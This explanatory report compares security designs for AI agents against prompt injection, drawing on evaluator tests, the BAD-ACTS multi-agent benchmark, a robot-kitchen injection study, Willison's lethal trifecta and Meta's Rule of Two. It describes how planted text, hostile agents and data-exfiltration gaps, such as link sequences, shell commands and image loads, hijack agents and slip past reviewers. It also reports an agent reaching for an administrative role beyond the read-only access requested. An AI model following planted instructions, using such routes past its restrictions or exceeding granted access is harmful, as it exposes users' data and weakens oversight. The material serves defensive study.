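A July 2026 test of two commercial coding agents meets most of these conditions. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both with each product's automatic reviewer checking the agent's actions and without permission checks. Both products used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs had built.

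The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. In every scenario, the agent came across planted instructions while doing its task. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

| Model and product | Attack success without review | Attack success with automatic review |
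|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code (average) | 0.09% | 0% |

There were 720 attempts per model in each setting, so the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 successes without review and 42 with it. The 0.09% for the Claude models corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

The Codex reviewer therefore reduced successful attacks by about 69%, whereas OpenAI had earlier found that it denied more than 90% of synthetic injection cases. The two tests used different attacks, which may explain the whole difference. The July result may also be lower because the reviewer only mattered when the planted text had already worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, and text that works on one model is more likely than average to work on another. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the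 current figure may differ.

For the Claude models, the test can't show how much auto mode adds, because a fall from two successes to none could easily be chance. A count of zero also doesn't establish that the reviewed agents are immune. The 72 scenarios are a better guide to the sample size than the number of attempts, because ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests. Even if about 4% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, there would be about a one in twenty chance that a sample of 72 included no vulnerable ones.

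The difference in attack success rate between the models was larger than the reduction from adding the reviewer. The Claude models without review had about one sixtieth the attack success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol with review. Testing only Codex with its reviewer and Claude Code without one would have led to the mistaken conclusion that autonomous agents are safer than tiered ones. The same error is possible whenever a study compares two designs that run on different models.

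The size of the gap may depend on how Trajectory Labs prepared the attacks. It optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. Attacks that work on one Claude model might carry over to its successors, which would make the low rate for the newer Claude models more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained those models to resist whatever had worked on Opus 4.7, in which case the attacks targeted weaknesses that Anthropic had fixed and OpenAI had not. In the public competition described earlier, attacks that beat a Claude model often worked on other models too.

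Trajectory Labs did not adapt the attacks to the newer Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol or either reviewer. The results therefore measure how well the systems resist attacks developed against other targets, whereas a determined attacker would have refined the attacks against the actual target.

The comparison between vendors has other limits. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, and the Claude models ran at least one step lower. Trajectory Labs left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. The OpenAI model did worse when it had to operate a browser through screenshots than when tools returned text, so the overall rate depends on the mix of tasks. Anthropic also reports no completion rate or false-alarm rate for these runs, so readers can't weigh the benefit of review against any disruption to legitimate tasks.

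### What changes when the attacker can keep trying

Persistent attackers often succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, even when it had safeguards. VentureBeat, drawing on the model's February 2026 system card, reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

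The agent's environment mattered more than the safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. Comparing an autonomous coding agent with a reviewed browser agent would therefore mainly measure the difference between coding and browsing.

Newer models do much better, although the rate still depends on the test. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to the model's system card. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5, and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two models in November that are stronger than Opus 5 and Fable 5.

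As models get better at resisting attacks, an automatic reviewer has fewer left to stop, and its effect is harder to measure. When only two of 2,160 attempts succeed, showing that a reviewer halved the success rate would take tens of thousands of attempts or much better attacks.

### Are several agents safer than one?

Tiered systems usually contain several models, but more models don't necessarily make a system safer. An extra agent acts as a check if it can stop an action and doesn't depend on the text that misled the first agent. Any extra agent, including one that acts as a check, adds a channel for attack if it reads untrusted content of its own or passes on messages that other agents obey.

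*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tests how far one bad agent can corrupt the others. The five multi-agent systems in its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, book travel, act as a personal assistant, write financial articles, write software and debate questions. Each agent has only the tools for its role. For example, only the messaging agent can send messages. The benchmark's core dataset lists 238 harmful actions.

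In the main experiment, one agent secretly worked for the attacker and tried to make another agent carry out a harmful action. Each agent took the hostile role in turn, and an action counted as achieved if at least one of them succeeded. Across eight models, the success rate ranged from 40% for Qwen3 to 82% for the larger of two Llama models.

These high rates don't show that several agents are less safe than one, because the main experiments include no single agent doing the same tasks. The design does suggest one advantage of dividing tools among agents. Nöther and colleagues excluded cases in which the hostile agent already had the tool it needed, since success would have been trivial. A hijacked agent that holds every tool is always in that position. With the tools divided, the hostile agent had to persuade a second agent, which sometimes refused. This advantage applies only after a takeover,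 and the experiment doesn't measure whether having more agents makes a takeover more likely.

A second experiment was closer to indirect prompt injection. The attacker planted instructions in a tool's output and controlled none of the agents. Attacks succeeded between 14% and 59% of the time across the six models tested this way. Each model was less vulnerable to planted text than to a hostile agent, though the difference for Qwen3 was only 2.5 percentage points.

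The researchers also suggest that centralised systems, in which one agent directs the others, and sequential ones, in which agents speak in a fixed order, are safer than hierarchies with several levels. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested each arrangement on different tasks with different tools. Hostile agents in the software-writing system, which was also centralised, succeeded more than 80% of the time on four of the eight models. When the attacker corrupted a tool instead, the centralised personal assistant was the most vulnerable system on four of the six models.

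BAD-ACTS gives clearer evidence about adding a check, because the researchers added one and changed nothing else. A guardian agent read the messages between the other agents and ended the run if one of them seemed hostile. It reduced the attack success rate by 63% on Mistral Nemo and 55% on the larger Llama model, but by only 30% on Command-R and 27% on GPT-4.1. The agents' plans in harmless runs were also graded by a model, and their quality did not differ significantly with the guardian present. All of these models are now old, and Nöther and colleagues offer the guardian as a baseline to test with stronger attacks.

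### One robot, two robots, three robots

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) comes closer to comparing one agent with several. It used a simulated kitchen in which one, two or three robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. GPT-4o-mini controlled all the robots. The attacker placed a false safety notice in the kitchen to make them break a mug and an egg. The table shows the results when the notice appeared in the observations of one or both robots, with five runs per row.

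| Robots | Who saw the notice | Harmful actions completed | Runs in which the food reached the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The only robot | 70% | 2 of 5 |
| Two | The first | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Two | The second | 80% | 0 of 5 |
| Two | Both | 100% | 3 of 5 |

Each run had two harmful actions, so the rates are 7, 8, 8 and 10 out of 10. Differences this small can't show that adding a second robot raises the risk.

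The study does show that an attack can spread from one robot to another. When only the first robot saw the notice, the second broke something in all five runs, and in three of five when the test was later repeated. The attack spread because a single model call chose the actions of every robot, so the input used to choose one robot's actions included text from the other's surroundings.

The attack never spread from the second robot to the first. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reaches the second robot's notice. That explanation is doubtful, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it starts generating output. The pattern also held with three robots, but its cause remains unclear, so relying on prompt order as a defence would be risky.

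Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the ordinary attack from spreading in all five runs. The share of harmful actions completed fell only from 90% to 50%, because the robot that saw the notice still obeyed it.

Separate calls closed the widest channel between the robots but left a narrower one open through their shared planner and memory. The researchers tried twelve reworded notices to exploit it. The twelfth, which presented the harmful action as a way to protect the food, reached the shared memory in all five of its runs. In four of them, the second robot repeated the false story in its written reasoning but still did its proper work. In one, it broke the egg after finishing its task.

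The system used one model-based component to plan, one to choose actions and one to verify progress, whatever the number of robots, but these did not amount to several tiers. The verifier judged only whether the task was complete, so no component was assigned to detect that a robot was breaking things. In 13 of the 30 attack runs in the study's main multi-robot experiments, the robots completed both the task and the attacker's goal, so checking only the task's result would not have revealed the attack.

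The source of an attack is also harder to find once the attack has spread between robots. A monitor that watched for harmful actions would often have flagged the second robot, which had never seen the notice. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore recommend tracing each action back to the input that led to it.

The study used one small model in one simulated kitchen, and the attacker's text entered the robots' observations directly instead of through a camera, so its rates don't carry over to an office assistant. The same questions still apply when a designer adds an agent to any system: what untrusted text the agent will see, who will act on its messages and which actions it can stop.

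### The lethal trifecta

A developer can also leave an agent unsupervised and remove some of its abilities instead of adding a reviewer. The programmer Simon Willison, who proposed the dual-LLM pattern, has argued for this approach since 2025, and the July test did not change his mind. In August 2026, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it stops injections.

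His doubt concerns attacks that look like part of the job. Suppose the instructions for a software package include a step to install a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals data. Installing such programs is routine, so a reviewer that checks whether the command serves the user's request has little reason to block it. If the agent has no access to valuable data, the theft fails even if the reviewer approves the command.

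*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data through planted text only if the agent has all three, so removing any one of them prevents the theft even if the model follows the planted instructions.

An email assistant has to read untrusted mail, and access to private data is usually the reason for having it. Willison therefore considers external communication the easiest of the three to remove. Vendors have usually fixed reported flaws this way too. But removing it takes more than blocking outgoing messages, because data can also reach a website's owner when the agent loads an image from the site or the user clicks a link the agent displays.

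Removing one ability rules out some useful work. Suppose a customer emails the office assistant to ask for a copy of last year's invoice. To help without supervision, the assistant must read mail from an outsider, search the company's files and send a document out. Together these abilities form the lethal trifecta, so the request must go to a person or to a narrower system, such as one that can send a document only to the customer's address in the company's records.

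People who connect tools from different suppliers can create the trifecta by accident. One tool may read private files, another fetch web pages and a third send messages, and none of the suppliers can see the combination. A single tool can also create the trifecta, as in Willison's example of a connector for the code-hosting service GitHub that could read public comments, open private repositories and publish changes.

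He rejects filters that catch most attacks as an alternative. In his view, catching even 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. This argument is weaker when failed attempts alert a defender or the possible loss is small.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta concerns data theft, but a hijacked agent can also delete files or corrupt records. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule of thumb that Fogel called helpful, covers such damage by broadening two of Willison's three abilities. Access to private data also includes access to sensitive systems, and communicating externally also includes changing things. An agent may have at most two of the three abilities in one session unless it is supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

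The Rule of Two excludes some tasks that the lethal trifecta would allow. For example, the office assistant might read suppliers' invoices overnight and enter them in the company's accounts, with no way to contact anyone outside. It cannot send data to an attacker, so the trifecta is incomplete. But a malicious invoice could still make it alter other entries, and under the Rule of Two it could not work unsupervised.

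Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email agent in three ways, each with a significant drawback. The first limits the agent to mail from trusted senders, which excludes most of the mail a busy person needs help with and fails if a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's message. The second denies the agent private data, which makes it suitable for testing but of little use with a real mailbox. The third lets the agent send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This is the most practical version, but it brings back human review for every message to a new contact. For email, the rule therefore leads to a design close to the reference system.

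Other jobs need less supervision. A research assistant can browse the web freely if its browser is isolated and isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. An internal coding agent can change production systems if software filters what it reads by author. An agent can also browse the internet and then open internal data, if it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening the data.

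In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) objected that the rule treats an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe, even though such an agent can do harm without access to private data. For example, a hijacked research assistant that can fill in forms on any website could post abuse or place false orders. Meta says the rule protects only against the most serious consequences, and acknowledges that an agent that follows it may still give the user false information. It also warns that the protection can fail if the user approves a request without reading it.

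### When a restriction has a gap

Several products have had restrictions that failed to block some attacks. The ordinary Claude chat assistant could read private memories of earlier conversations and fetch web pages. To stop it from sending data out in a web address, Anthropic let it visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. A researcher, Ayush Paul, showed that a hostile site could extract private details through the sequence of links the assistant chose, and he obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the assistant from following links on fetched pages.

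Willison's collection includes other gaps of this kind. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its agent from opening protected files, but the restriction did not cover shell commands, so the agent used one to reach them. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval because its designers had not counted such messages as external communication. Researchers found that opening one could load an image from an attacker's site and leak data.

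A checking model may stop an attack on one attempt and miss it on the next, whereas a gap in a rule lets the attack through whenever the agent follows the planted text, for every user, until the vendor closes it. Once the gap is closed, rewording the attack will not make the old route work again, but a retrained checking model may still miss a variation of an attack it has learned to stop.

OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, restricts the agent's outgoing network requests so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. Planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's head of security said the mode is "not meant for everyone" because it reduces what ChatGPT can do, and recommended it for people at higher risk. Willison welcomed the design because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but he inferred from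 its existence that the normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Restriction can also be too coarse to express what the user wants. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there. A reviewer can make finer distinctions. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude Code for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. There was no attacker, so a comparison based only on injections would miss this benefit of review.

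### The four designs side by side

None of these tests applies the same attacks to an unreviewed agent, a restricted one, a model-reviewed one and a human-reviewed one, but a rough calculation can compare the two kinds of review. In the studies of human reviewers, people stopped between 14% and 76% of unwanted actions. If they had stopped the same shares of the 137 attacks that succeeded against the unreviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, between 33 and 118 would still have succeeded, compared with 42 under automatic review. This estimate assumes that people would recognise these attacks as easily as the actions in those studies. The 76% figure also comes from an experiment in which half the requests were violations, so automatic review would probably have done better than people in ordinary use.

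Human review also requires far more attention. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These users may have been more productive to begin with, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

A reviewed agent can attempt any task, but each check slows it down, while a restricted agent runs at nearly full speed but cannot do certain tasks at all. This loss of capability can be small for an agent with a narrow job and severe for a general assistant, as the tests of CaMeL in hierarchies showed. Developers can combine the designs. Claude Code, for example, applies fixed rules before its checking model and can fall back on the user. The table treats each design separately.

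| Design | What stops an attack | What gets through | Cost in utility | Cost in delay | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | The model's own resistance | Any planted instruction that the model follows | None | None | None during the task |
| Unreviewed but restricted | Software that makes some actions impossible | Harm done with permitted actions, and gaps in the rules | Tasks that need a forbidden ability | Very little | Writing and maintaining the rules |
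| Model-reviewed | The checking model's verdict | Actions that resemble the user's request, and attacks that fool both models | Legitimate actions blocked by mistake | An extra model call for many actions | Occasional referrals |
| Human-reviewed | A person's decision | Harm that the prompt doesn't reveal, and requests approved out of habit or trust | Legitimate actions refused, and work left waiting | Often 15 to 40 seconds per decision, or hours if nobody is available | High, and rising with every prompt |
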